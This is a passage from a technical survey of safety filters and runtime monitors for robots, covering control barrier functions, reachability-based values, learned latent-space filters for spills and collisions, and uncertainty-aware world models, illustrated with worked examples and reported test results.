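The simplest filter leaves the nominal policy alone while the value is positive and switches to the safest available action at the edge of the tube, so it intervenes as late as possible. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) explains that the safest action is often an extreme one, such as full braking, and that sudden switches make the robot's motion jittery. The paper also derives smoother filters, which compute the set of actions that keep the robot safe and move the proposed action into that set.

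Many smooth filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the region where the robot should stay and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Well inside the region, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. At each step, the filter looks for the action that satisfies this condition and minimizes ‖u − u_nom‖², the squared difference from the nominal policy's action. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly enough to control a moving robot. If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged.

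The cart can use its safety value as h. If u is the cart's acceleration and a is the strongest braking the floor allows, the condition becomes u ≤ a(γh/v − 1). The table gives the highest permitted acceleration at 2 m/s, with γ = 1 per second.

| Gap | Good floor | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 1 m/s² | 0 (hold speed) |
| 5 m | 0.5 m/s² | −0.25 m/s² |
| 4 m | 0 (hold speed) | −0.5 m/s² (full braking) |
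| 3 m | −0.5 m/s² | No solution |
| 2 m | −1 m/s² (full braking) | No solution |

On the good floor, a cart travelling at a constant speed starts to brake gently 4 m from the block, whereas the switching filter would brake fully at 2 m. A larger γ delays the braking but makes it more abrupt.

At 3 m on the slippery floor, the condition requires braking at 0.75 m/s², more than the floor allows. Filters usually handle such cases by permitting violations of the condition at a heavy penalty. The program then always returns an action, but Derajić notes that the safety guarantee applies only while the violation is zero.

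The hard part is finding a suitable h. The gap alone doesn't work because its rate of change is −v, and braking harder doesn't change the cart's speed at that instant, so the condition wouldn't determine how hard to brake. A safety value from reachability includes the speed and covers the largest region that the physics allows. But it may have kinks where its slope is undefined, so Derajić calls it only a candidate for a barrier function.

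### A robot dog that reads lidar

Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, made observation-dependent safety values practical for a walking robot by moving the slow calculation into training. They generated 1,000 simulated environments, each with one to ten round obstacles, and solved the reachability problem for each on a grid of 600,000 states (100 × 100 × 60). They then trained a neural network to predict the safety value and its slope from the robot's state and a lidar scan in 100 directions. Generating the data took about 35 minutes and training about eight hours, both on a single graphics card.

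The grid was manageable because the model reduces the robot to three numbers, two for its position and one for its heading. The filter controls only the forward speed and turning rate, and a separate walking controller converts these commands into leg movements. The model treats slipping, stumbling and slow responses as disturbances by an opponent that can push the robot up to a certain speed and turn it up to a certain rate. High enough limits cover any modelling error but also make the filter more cautious.

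The robot estimates this limit as it walks. It compares its current position with the one the model predicts from the last two seconds of commands. If the model predicted 3 m of progress and the robot made only 2.6 m, the error is 0.4 m, or 0.2 m/s. The robot collects these errors over a two-second window, discards the most extreme ones and sets the limit at the mean plus two standard deviations. The network also takes the limit as input, so a robot that has been slipping keeps further from obstacles. Because the estimate uses only past motion, the robot can't allow for a wet patch it hasn't reached yet.

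Lin and colleagues used a form of conformal calibration to protect against errors in the network. They measured how far the network overestimated the true value at 10 million points drawn from 100 further environments. A margin of 0.22 m covered the error in 90% of cases, 0.49 m in 99%, and 0.99 m in 99.9%. They chose 0.49 m, so the filter intervenes when the predicted value falls to 0.49 m instead of zero. The large sample makes these percentages precise for the simulated environments, but it includes only 100 arrangements of round obstacles. A building with long walls and narrow doors might produce larger errors.

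The tests used a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, in simulation and in the real world. The same filter protected learned policies, conventional planners and human operators without retraining, even when an operator deliberately steered towards obstacles. The settings included narrow corridors, rough ground, outside pushes and moving obstacles. The filter's success across these controllers and settings is the strongest evidence for separating the safety function from the policy. The moving obstacles went beyond what the filter was trained for, because the network learned from stationary scenes and has no input for an obstacle's speed.

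### Learning only the correction

Lin and colleagues' network has to learn the shape of the obstacles as well as the effects of the robot's motion, so it can make mistakes anywhere, even inside an obstacle that the scan shows clearly.

Derajić's method rules out mistakes inside obstacles that the sensors have detected. The smallest future distance to an obstacle can never exceed the present distance, so V is always less than or equal to l. The method therefore writes the value as

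V(x | o) = l(x | o) − r(x | o), with r ≥ 0.

Ordinary software calculates the distance l from the sensor data, and the network learns only the correction r. The network's output layer cannot produce a negative number.

For the cart, the correction r is the braking distance. At a point 0.2 m inside the block, l is −0.2 m. The network can only subtract from l, however badly it has learned, so the predicted value there stays negative and the predicted safe set can't extend into the block. The correction is also easier to learn than the full value, because the braking distance is the same wherever the block stands.

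The construction gives no such protection in front of the obstacle. When the cart is 3 m from the block on the slippery floor, the true correction is 4 m. If the network outputs 2 m, the predicted value is 3 − 2 = 1 m instead of −1 m, and the monitor misses the hazard. Derajić acknowledges this limit, which matters because a monitor has to decide before the robot reaches the obstacle. Calibration, as Lin and colleagues use it, addresses errors in front of the obstacle, and the two methods could be combined.

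In one version of Derajić's design, a large network processes each new observation once and generates the weights of a much smaller network. The controller can then query the small network many times before the next observation arrives. A later version replaces the grid with a search over the robot's most extreme actions, such as full braking or a full turn, and handles systems with up to 13 state variables.

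In simulations and tests on ground robots and drones, these methods avoided collisions better than methods based on distance alone or on hand-designed functions. The advantage was especially clear among moving obstacles and with planners that look only a short way ahead. Derajić treats such results as support for the learned functions, but not as a substitute for proof.

### Obstacles that move or appear

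A person walking towards a robot shrinks the robot's safe set even if the robot stands still. Derajić handles this with a barrier function that gives a safety value for one robot and one moving obstacle, using the obstacle's position relative to the robot. In these coordinates, a collision looks the same wherever the two meet, so the reachability problem doesn't have to be solved again for each new location. During operation, the filter evaluates the function for every detected obstacle and combines the results with a smooth version of the minimum, so the number of obstacles can change without retraining.

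Combining pairs in this way can miss unavoidable collisions. If a robot can avoid one pedestrian by swerving left and another by swerving right, both pairwise values are positive, even if the robot cannot avoid both pedestrians at once.

Obstacles that come into view create a different problem. When a scan reveals one, the filter has to replace its barrier with a new one, and the guarantee under the old barrier doesn't carry over. Derajić gives two conditions for staying safe:

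- Any obstacle that the robot hasn't yet detected must be far enough away for the robot to avoid it once it appears.
- At the moment of the swap, the robot's state must lie inside the safe set of the new barrier.

The first condition links speed to sensing range. At 2 m/s on the slippery floor, the cart needs 4 m to stop. If it scans ten times a second, it may travel another 0.2 m before it detects a block, so its sensors need a range of at least 4.2 m. At 4 m/s, they would need 16.4 m. A longer range doesn't help if a shelf hides a person until the cart is 1 m away. The cart would have to pass the shelf at less than 1 m/s, because braking from 1 m/s takes the full 1 m, even before adding the distance traveled between scans.

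Meeting the first condition doesn't ensure the second. The robot may be able to avoid the new obstacle, but only by turning towards one it already knew about. The filter must therefore check the second condition at every swap or keep an extra margin in advance.

### Different inputs for the policy and the filter

Some filters predict the fallback policy's path after every scan instead of learning a value function. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) presents one built for a Unitree Go2 robot dog. Ten times a second, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot came to a stop now. It checks 20 moments over the next four seconds against the obstacle points from 120 lidar beams, and also tests whether the robot would end in a state where it can remain safe. It combines the margins from all these checks with a smooth minimum and uses the result as the barrier function.

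With a single barrier condition, a formula gives the smallest correction directly. The whole calculation takes about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 milliseconds for a quadratic program that keeps all the conditions separate. Like the cart's braking-only monitor, the filter may reject commands that would have been safe with a swerve.

The policy and the filter receive different information:

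| Information | Policy | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Current lidar scan | Yes | Yes |
| Previous commands | Yes | Yes |
| Distance and direction to the goal | Yes | No |
| Measured speed and turning rate | Yes | No |

Leaving out the goal is sensible, since it has no bearing on collisions, but omitting the measured speed is riskier because the filter calculates as if the robot were moving as last commanded. If the robot is told to stop but slides on at 1 m/s, the policy receives the true speed while the filter uses zero. The filter's model also lets speed decay exponentially at a rate of 8 per second, so it predicts that a robot walking at 2 m/s will stop within 2/8 = 0.25 m on any floor. An extra 0.6 m of clearance at the end of the predicted path leaves some room for error.

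Cinun and Hu trained policies on five maps and tested them on three unfamiliar maps in simulation (500 episodes each) and on two real layouts (30 trials each). The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal. The middle column is for a barrier filter that doesn't predict a stopping path. Each policy trained with the same filter it used in the test.

| Test | No filter | Barrier without prediction | SAFTER |
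|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, similar to training | 34.2 | 69.0 | 98.8 |
| Simulation, narrower passages | 20.8 | 48.4 | 88.6 |
| Simulation, new shapes and tighter gaps | 17.4 | 33.8 | 61.4 |
| Real layout 1 | 10.0 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| Real layout 2 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 76.7 |

Looking ahead clearly helps, but the results don't show how much of the protection comes from the filter itself. On the training maps, the SAFTER policy succeeded in 95.1% of runs even with its filter off, and 99.7% with it on.

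During training, SAFTER calculates how a small change in the proposed command would change the filter's corrected command, and the policy learns from this. A further experiment replaced that calculation with a crude approximation but left the filter's corrections as they were. On the hardest map, success dropped from 61.4% to 6.2%, and all the other runs ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. If the filter's guarantee held for the simulated robot, it would prevent collisions however the policy was trained. The failures must therefore come from gaps in the guarantee or from falls, which the filter doesn't model.

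Cinun and Hu list several such gaps. The filter checks the predicted path only at certain moments, updates only ten times a second and assumes that the walking controller follows commands accurately. The guarantee also doesn't cover hidden obstacles, moving obstacles missing from the model or arbitrary lidar noise. The obstacles on the test maps didn't move, so obstacle motion can't explain the failures there.

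### From full scene knowledge to camera images

An ordinary camera doesn't measure distance, so a filter can't calculate l directly from its images. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a photorealistic simulation of a real place, which provides the exact positions of every obstacle and of a walking person. A "teacher" filter uses these positions to correct proposed commands with a quadratic program. A "student" network then learns to produce the same corrections from three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed command.

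The teacher uses the simulator's data on static obstacles only within the camera's field of view, and on the person only if they were in view in at least one of the three images. Otherwise, it would sometimes brake for a person the camera hadn't shown, and the student couldn't learn when to do the same.

If the person has just left the picture, the teacher estimates their position from their last known speed and direction. It adds a safety margin in case the estimate is wrong. The margin is larger along the direction of travel than across it, because pedestrians change speed more often than they turn sharply.

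The table gives average results, in per cent, for three simulated places and three nominal policies.

| Filter | Reached the goal | No collision | Hit the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 53.0 | 21.6 |
| Teacher | 76.8 | 91.5 | 7.3 |
| Student | 74.0 | 86.1 | 10.8 |
| Teacher without the margin | 74.6 | 87.4 | 12.1 |
| Student without the margin | 73.6 | 82.8 | 15.3 |

The student performs nearly as well as the teacher, although it receives only images, a speed and a command. Removing the margin for the person's speed increased collisions with the person in both cases. The student must therefore have learned some of the teacher's caution around people from the images, without being given their speeds.

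Yoo and colleagues also ran 90 real-world trials without the filter and 90 with it, in the same three places. With the filter, the number of collision-free trials rose from 39 to 71 and the number that reached the goal rose from 37 to 62, but 19 trials still ended in a collision. The researchers trained a separate student for each place, so the results don't show how a student would perform in a building it hadn't trained on.

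The student outputs only a corrected command, so engineers can't add a calibrated margin to a safety value the way Lin and colleagues did. Other camera filters do compute a safety value, from latent representations.

### Obstacles that the sensors miss

A safety value accounts only for the obstacles in the observation, which may not be all the obstacles in the room. Wei, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors*, point out that a robot can keep clear of the sensed points and still hit parts of obstacles that those points don't represent. For example, a lidar that scans in a horizontal plane near the floor may detect a table's legs but miss its top. The safety value could then be well above zero while a tall robot drives into the table's edge.

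Derajić's correction can't help here because the distance l is already wrong. Wei and colleagues increase the required clearance to cover errors in the sensed points, but this works only if the errors have a known limit.

They also note that barrier filters can create unwanted resting points, where the robot stays safe but makes no progress. Yoo and colleagues' results show this lack of progress, with the share of simulated runs that timed out rising from 4.1% without a filter to 12.1% with the student filter.

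### Corrections that destabilize the rest of the system

A filter can also cause a failure that its safety rule doesn't cover. Suppose the cart is balancing a pole, and the barrier function depends only on the cart's speed and its distance from the block. If the pole starts to lean towards the block, the cart has to accelerate in that direction to get back underneath the pole. The filter makes the cart brake instead, so the cart stops short of the block, as the rule requires, but the pole tips further and falls over.

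Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, analyse this problem mathematically. They separate the barrier value h and its rates of change from the remaining part of the system's state, which the barrier condition doesn't control. In a simple case, suppose that this remaining part is a single quantity y that follows

dy/dt = y − h.

Left alone, y moves away from zero ever faster. A large enough h brings a positive y back toward zero, but only a negative h could bring back a negative y, and the filter prevents h from becoming negative. If y starts at −1, it will therefore be at or below −e² ≈ −7.4 after two seconds, whatever the nominal policy does. Without the filter, the policy could have brought y back by letting h become negative for a moment.

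Choi and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, the full state can stay bounded if non-negative inputs can stabilize the part that the barrier doesn't control. They recommend that engineers check this before using a barrier filter. Designers could also include the neglected part in the safety function, for example by adding the pole's angle to the state and its fall to the failure set.

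The robot dogs' filters similarly leave out balance, since their models contain position and heading but not the body's tilt. The walking controller has to keep the robot upright during sudden corrections. Adding the tilt and its rate of change to Lin and colleagues' grid, with 60 values for each, would increase it from 600,000 states to more than 2 billion.

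## Filters that learn environment features from images

A safety function for collisions can start from the distance to the nearest obstacle, but other failures have no such formula. For example, a robot arm may have to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. An engineer would need the position of every sweet to write a failure function. They would also need equations for how the soft bag folds and how the sweets slide over each other to predict a spill. Yet anyone can tell from a photo whether there are sweets on the table.

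Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used labels of this kind to build a monitor they call a latent safety filter. The labels mark only spills that have already happened, so the filter also has to learn which situations make a spill unavoidable, as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does for collisions. For example, if the arm yanks the closed end of the bag upwards, the sweets will fall out even if the arm stops immediately.

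### From labelled images to a safety value

The filter has five parts:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's own position readings into a latent z.
2. A transition model predicts the next latent, ẑ′, from the current latent and an action. The encoder and the transition model together form the world model, which learns from recordings of images and actions.
3. A failure classifier gives each latent a score ℓ(z). People label recorded images as safe or failed, and training pushes the score above a small margin δ for safe images and below −δ for failed ones.
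4. A safety value function V(z) estimates the lowest score that will occur if the robot acts as safely as it can. Alongside it, a fallback policy learns the actions that keep this value high.
5. A switch decides who controls the robot. It predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to and passes the action if V(ẑ′) is above a threshold. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

The classifier's score replaces the distance to the obstacle, and the value function satisfies

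V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(ẑ′)}.

As γ approaches 1, this becomes the recursion for the cart. Setting γ slightly below 1 ensures that the equation has only one solution. A latent contains far too many numbers to compute V on a grid, so a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates V.

The algorithm trains inside the world model. It encodes a recorded image, tries actions and checks which predicted latents the classifier scores as failures. In one experiment, each simulated run stopped after 25 steps, because longer predictions can drift away from anything in the recordings. This stage causes no real spills of sweets, but the recordings must already include some, because the filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict.

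The robot dogs' safety functions took the agent state and the sensed surroundings as separate inputs, whereas a latent mixes the two. In the bag experiment, the latent has 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers, and an engineer can't read the gripper's height or the width of the bag's opening directly from any of them. This rules out safeguards such as Derajić's exact distance calculation and makes it hard to notice if the encoder has dropped a feature that matters for safety.

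### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a problem with a known answer, a simulated car that has to steer round a disc. The filter received small images and the car's heading. It classified 97.6% of states correctly, almost as many as a filter that received the car's exact position (98.0%). The fallback policy succeeded from 240 of 250 starting states in which the car could still avoid the disc, compared with 246 for the filter with the exact position.

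They then removed right turns from the recordings. The new filter treated states as lost if only a right turn could save the car. Here the missing data made the filter too cautious, but missing data can also make a filter not cautious enough.

The next test used a safety rule that can't be expressed as a distance. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, and could touch and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect a fallen block until step 28. The table gives the results of 50 runs per filter. The risk filters used the same world model and classifier but estimated the risk of failure instead of a safety value.

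| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced failures without making the arm stall, but one run in five still failed. The improvement over using no filter was eight runs, so chance may explain part of it.

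For the hardware test, the researchers recorded a real robot arm handling a bag of Skittles 1,300 times. The arm moved at random in 1,000 recordings, picked up the bag safely in 150, and spilled some Skittles in 150. The researchers trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. The opening was sealed from the inside, so nothing in the demonstrations showed that lifting the bag this way causes spills.

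This policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs (73%) without the filter and 4 of 15 (27%) with it. Three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. A policy trained on good demonstrations spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, both with and without the filter.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder produced similar latents for similar-looking bags, while the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If so, the filter could identify the new bags but not predict how they would move. The researchers give no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all contain errors.

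### Choosing the failure condition with a photo

A latent safety filter learns one failure condition, and changing that condition requires retraining the value function. This is inconvenient for a robot that must keep crumbs out of one part of a table one day and sweep them into that part the next. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user show the filter a photo of what it should prevent.

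The filter encodes the photo into a latent and measures how similar the current latent is to it. Similarity between raw latents is a poor guide, because two images can resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the failure. A small extra network, the projector, therefore converts both latents into shorter descriptions that emphasize the relevant features, such as where the objects are. The failure score is

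ℓ(z; z_c) = −cos(z̃, z̃_c),

where z_c is the photo's latent and the tildes mark the projected versions. The score is −1 when the two descriptions point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Any state that scores at or below a threshold counts as a failure. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using pairs of images labelled as similar, so that a chosen share of such pairs, for example 90%, falls within it.

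During training, the algorithm picks random images from the recordings and treats each one as the failure to avoid. The value function takes the image's latent as a second input, so it doesn't need retraining when the user supplies a new photo.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with 50 different failure images. The fallback policy kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starting states, compared with 90.8% for a latent filter trained on a single fixed failure. Without the projector, the figure was 83.6%. Users can also choose how much distance the filter keeps. Using the same value function throughout, the researchers labelled positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of each other as similar, and the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m respectively.

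In a hardware test of AnySafe, a robot arm swept chocolates across a table, and a photo showed the area they had to stay away from. The researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps that headed for that area, and AnySafe kept the chocolates outside the calibrated distance more than 98% of the time. They also trained three ordinary latent filters, each for a different area. When the photo showed a place between two of those areas, only AnySafe reacted.

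The photo must show something that also appears in the world model's recordings. Preparing the filter also takes more work than labelling images as safe or failed, because the projector learned from the chocolates' positions in 300 labelled recordings, and someone had to decide that position was the relevant feature. It is less clear what would make two images of a half-open bag "similar" with respect to spilling. The calibration guarantee covers only the similarity score, but Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the learned value function, assuming its errors are small.

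### Smooth corrections instead of a switch

Switching to a fallback policy can prevent a spill, but the fallback doesn't try to finish the task. A control barrier filter would change the action only as much as safety requires. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* why a latent safety filter's value function doesn't work well for this purpose, and how to fix it.

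A classifier's score jumps from "safe" to "failed" with little in between. Suppose the cart's monitor replaced the gap with a signal that was 1 until the cart touched the block and −1 afterwards. The safety value would be 1 in every state from which the cart could still stop. Coasting and braking gently would have the same value until the cart was almost too close to stop, so the filter couldn't use the value to choose the better correction.

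The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the steepest slope of the value function is at most a fixed multiple of the steepest slope of the score, so a gradual score leads to a gradual value function. To make the score gradual, they add a training penalty that keeps the classifier's slope close to a chosen number at points between safe and failed latents. The penalty requires no extra labels. In a car simulation, it reduced the largest step-to-step change in the score from an average of 1.2 to 0.17.

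The other problem is that the value function learns mainly from the fallback policy's cautious actions, but a barrier filter uses it to evaluate the nominal policy's actions. The solution is to collect half of the training runs with a policy that performs the task.

At each step, the finished filter generates thousands of possible actions and keeps those that satisfy

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(Q(z, a_safe) − ε),

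where Q(z, a) is the safety value after action a, a_safe is the fallback policy's action, ε is a small safety margin and α sets how quickly the value may fall. If the safest action has a value of 0.65, with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the filter accepts actions with a value of at least 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.56. It then chooses the one closest to what the nominal policy proposed. Checking 7,600 actions takes about 10 milliseconds.

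The hardware test again used a bag of Skittles, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions, or 60 per filter.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Stalled | Spilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Switch to fallback | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Barrier filter without the slope penalty | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Barrier filter with the slope penalty | 80% | 20% | 0% |

All three filters prevented spills, but only the last one turned many of the unsafe lifts into safe ones. Its remaining stalls all came from one starting position, where its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations that the nominal policy hadn't learned to handle. Zero spills in 60 trials is still compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. In a separate test, a barrier filter whose value function had not learned from the task policy let the arm spill in 20% of trials.

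### Camera and lidar on a humanoid robot

Latent filters can also use sensors other than cameras. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, compares filters that use a camera, lidar or both on a Unitree G1 humanoid. All of them learned to keep the robot at least 1 m from obstacles. Li used measured distances as the training signal, so nobody had to label images.

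In simulation, the robot walked between random points in a 7 by 6 m area with up to two bins near its path. Li then adapted the filters to the real robot using 157 recordings of a person steering it by remote control. The real-world test used ten layouts with a bin close to the robot's direct path. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision and the percentage in which it collided.

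| Filter | Simulation: success | Simulation: collision | Real robot: success | Real robot: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 49 | 0 | 100 |
| Camera | 72 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Lidar | 79 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Camera and lidar | 79 | 18 | 80 | 10 |

These filters evaluate the current latent and the proposed action directly. Li also tested versions that first use a world model to predict the next latent. On the real robot, this raised the camera-only filter's success rate from 40% to 50% and lowered its collision rate from 50% to 40%, but did not change either rate for the other two filters.

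Small differences in these results mean little. Each run on the real robot changes a rate by ten percentage points, and the success and collision rates for the unfiltered simulation add up to 104%, although no run can count as both. The camera's disadvantage is more convincing because it appears both in simulation and on the real robot. It was even larger before Li adapted the filters to real data, when the robot collided in eight of ten runs with the camera and in three with lidar.

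A distance sensor is therefore the better choice for avoiding collisions, and adding a camera may help a little. The case for learning from images is strongest for failures such as spills, which a distance sensor can't detect.

### When the world model predicts safety by mistake

The most serious objection to latent filters is that a world model can predict a safe outcome for an action missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car that must stay out of a rectangular area. The training recordings contained no examples of the car entering the area. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere.

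Such errors affect the fallback policy as well as the monitor. The policy learns to choose actions with a high safety value, so it can learn to choose a dangerous action whose value is mistakenly high.

A world model's false prediction can look normal, so a filter that only checks for unusual predicted latents can miss it. Seo and colleagues tested such a filter in a setting where the recordings contained no failures, and it identified only 56% of the unsafe states. Their own method, which checks whether the world model has enough data about a given action in a given situation, identified 95%.

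### Treating unfamiliar outcomes as failures

The method trains several additional networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and action. The networks start from different random weights. They learn to make similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but their predictions tend to differ where there is little.

Each network predicts a range of outcomes, described by a mean and a spread. This makes it possible to separate a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, such as the way a falling block bounces. The uncertainty score is

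u = H(combined prediction) − average H(individual predictions),

where H is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Suppose two networks each predict a single number with the same spread σ. If their means are equal, u is 0, however large σ is. If their means are 2σ apart, u is about 0.38, and as they move further apart, it approaches 0.69.

The filter then replaces the classifier's score with

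min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold ε. The value function and the fallback policy learn from the new score, so the robot avoids unfamiliar situations in the same way as known failures.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without letting the top block fall off. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

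| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Same, but without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The uncertainty-aware filter failed a third less often than the ordinary latent filter. Leaving randomness in the score reduced failures slightly further, but the arm stalled much more often. Even the better version intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter.

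The researchers also tested both filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga, using a world model trained on 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, the uncertainty-aware filter prevented more collapses than the ordinary one.

Seo and colleagues have no examples of truly unknown situations to calibrate with, so they set ε using only familiar runs. Conformal calibration then ensures that, in most new runs of the same kind, the filter flags at most a small share of steps as unfamiliar. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar transitions the filter misses. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can also be wrong in familiar situations.

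### Responding to observed prediction errors

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulates a car that enters a slippery area, where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings. The networks' disagreement barely changed, and the car hit an obstacle. The car also collided when it used a filter called ACoFi, which compares the value function's estimates before and after each step. Both estimates came from the same faulty world model, so they matched even though they were wrong.

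Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what happens next. After every step, their filter measures the distance between the predicted latent and the one that the encoder produces from the new image. It uses the recent errors to choose a radius q, then searches all latents within that radius of the next prediction for the lowest safety value:

V̄(ẑ′) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ′‖ ≤ q.

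If V̄ is at or below the threshold, the fallback policy takes over. The radius grows with prediction error, so the filter intervenes rarely when predictions are accurate and more often when errors are large.

The filter sets the radius using adaptive conformal inference. With a target miss rate of 20%, it starts from the 80th percentile of past errors. If the next error is larger than the radius (a miss), the filter moves to a higher percentile, and if it is smaller (a hit), to a slightly lower one. With the step size that Cao and Bansal use, a miss on the first step would move it to the 84th percentile and a hit to the 79th. A separate calibration sets a maximum radius, which the filter uses at the start, when it has few past errors.

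In the slippery area, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures. When they delayed the images or changed the world model's time step, the uncertainty-aware filter of Seo and colleagues failed least often but frequently stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter succeeded most often and failed much less often than ACoFi or an ordinary latent filter.

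In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. Under familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, only the uncertainty-aware filter and the new filter still prevented many. When the images arrived ten steps late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 18 for the ordinary latent filter, but it was still fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

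Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With a probability of at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps in which this happens is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(Tλ),

where α is the target miss rate, α_traj and α_cal are tolerances used in setting the maximum radius, λ is the step size and T is the number of steps. The hardware test used α = 0.2, α_traj = α_cal = 0.25 and λ = 0.05. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.85/7.5, or about 56% of steps, and it holds with a probability of only 75%.

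Stricter settings would give a stronger limit on prediction errors, but this still wouldn't limit failures, because the value function can assign the wrong value to the true latent even when it lies within the radius. The proof also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and the filter can break this condition by making recovery moves that the calibration runs don't contain. Like the robot dog's estimate of slipping, the filter reacts only to errors that have already occurred.

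## Monitors that predict failures from the agent's own behaviour

An agent that has learned a task has also learned something about its surroundings, so if it expects little reward from any of its actions, it may be at risk of failing, whether the cause is a block, a cliff or another car. A monitor can therefore learn from past episodes (complete runs of the task) which patterns in the agent's behaviour tend to precede failure. The monitor doesn't need a model of the environment or its own sensors.

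Zolfagharian and colleagues first posted SMARLA, an early monitor of this kind, in 2023. It raises an alarm but never changes the agent's actions. Its only input is the agent's Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking each action in the current state. Agents trained by Q-learning already calculate these values and normally choose the action with the highest one, so SMARLA doesn't need access to the agent's network or training data.

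### Grouping states by their Q-values

An agent rarely encounters exactly the same state twice, so SMARLA groups similar states into abstract states. It divides each Q-value by a number d and rounds the result up to a whole number. Two states s₁ and s₂ share an abstract state if these whole numbers match for every action a:

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉.

Suppose the cart can hold its speed, brake or steer, and d is 0.2.

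| Situation | Q-value: hold | Q-value: brake | Q-value: steer | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 m ahead | 1.05 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 6, 8, 9 |
| Person approaching from the left | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.63 | 6, 8, 9 |
| Empty corridor | 1.93 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 10, 8, 9 |

The block and the person look nothing alike, but they lead to the same abstract state because the agent expects similar rewards in both situations. In a shield's safety abstraction, by contrast, engineers choose the features that the safety rule depends on.

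If d is too large, safe and dangerous states end up in the same group. If it is too small, there are so many groups that the monitor has few examples of each. The best value depends on the reward function, so engineers have to search for it again for each task. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose 0.11 for one of their tasks and 5 for another.

### From an episode to an alarm

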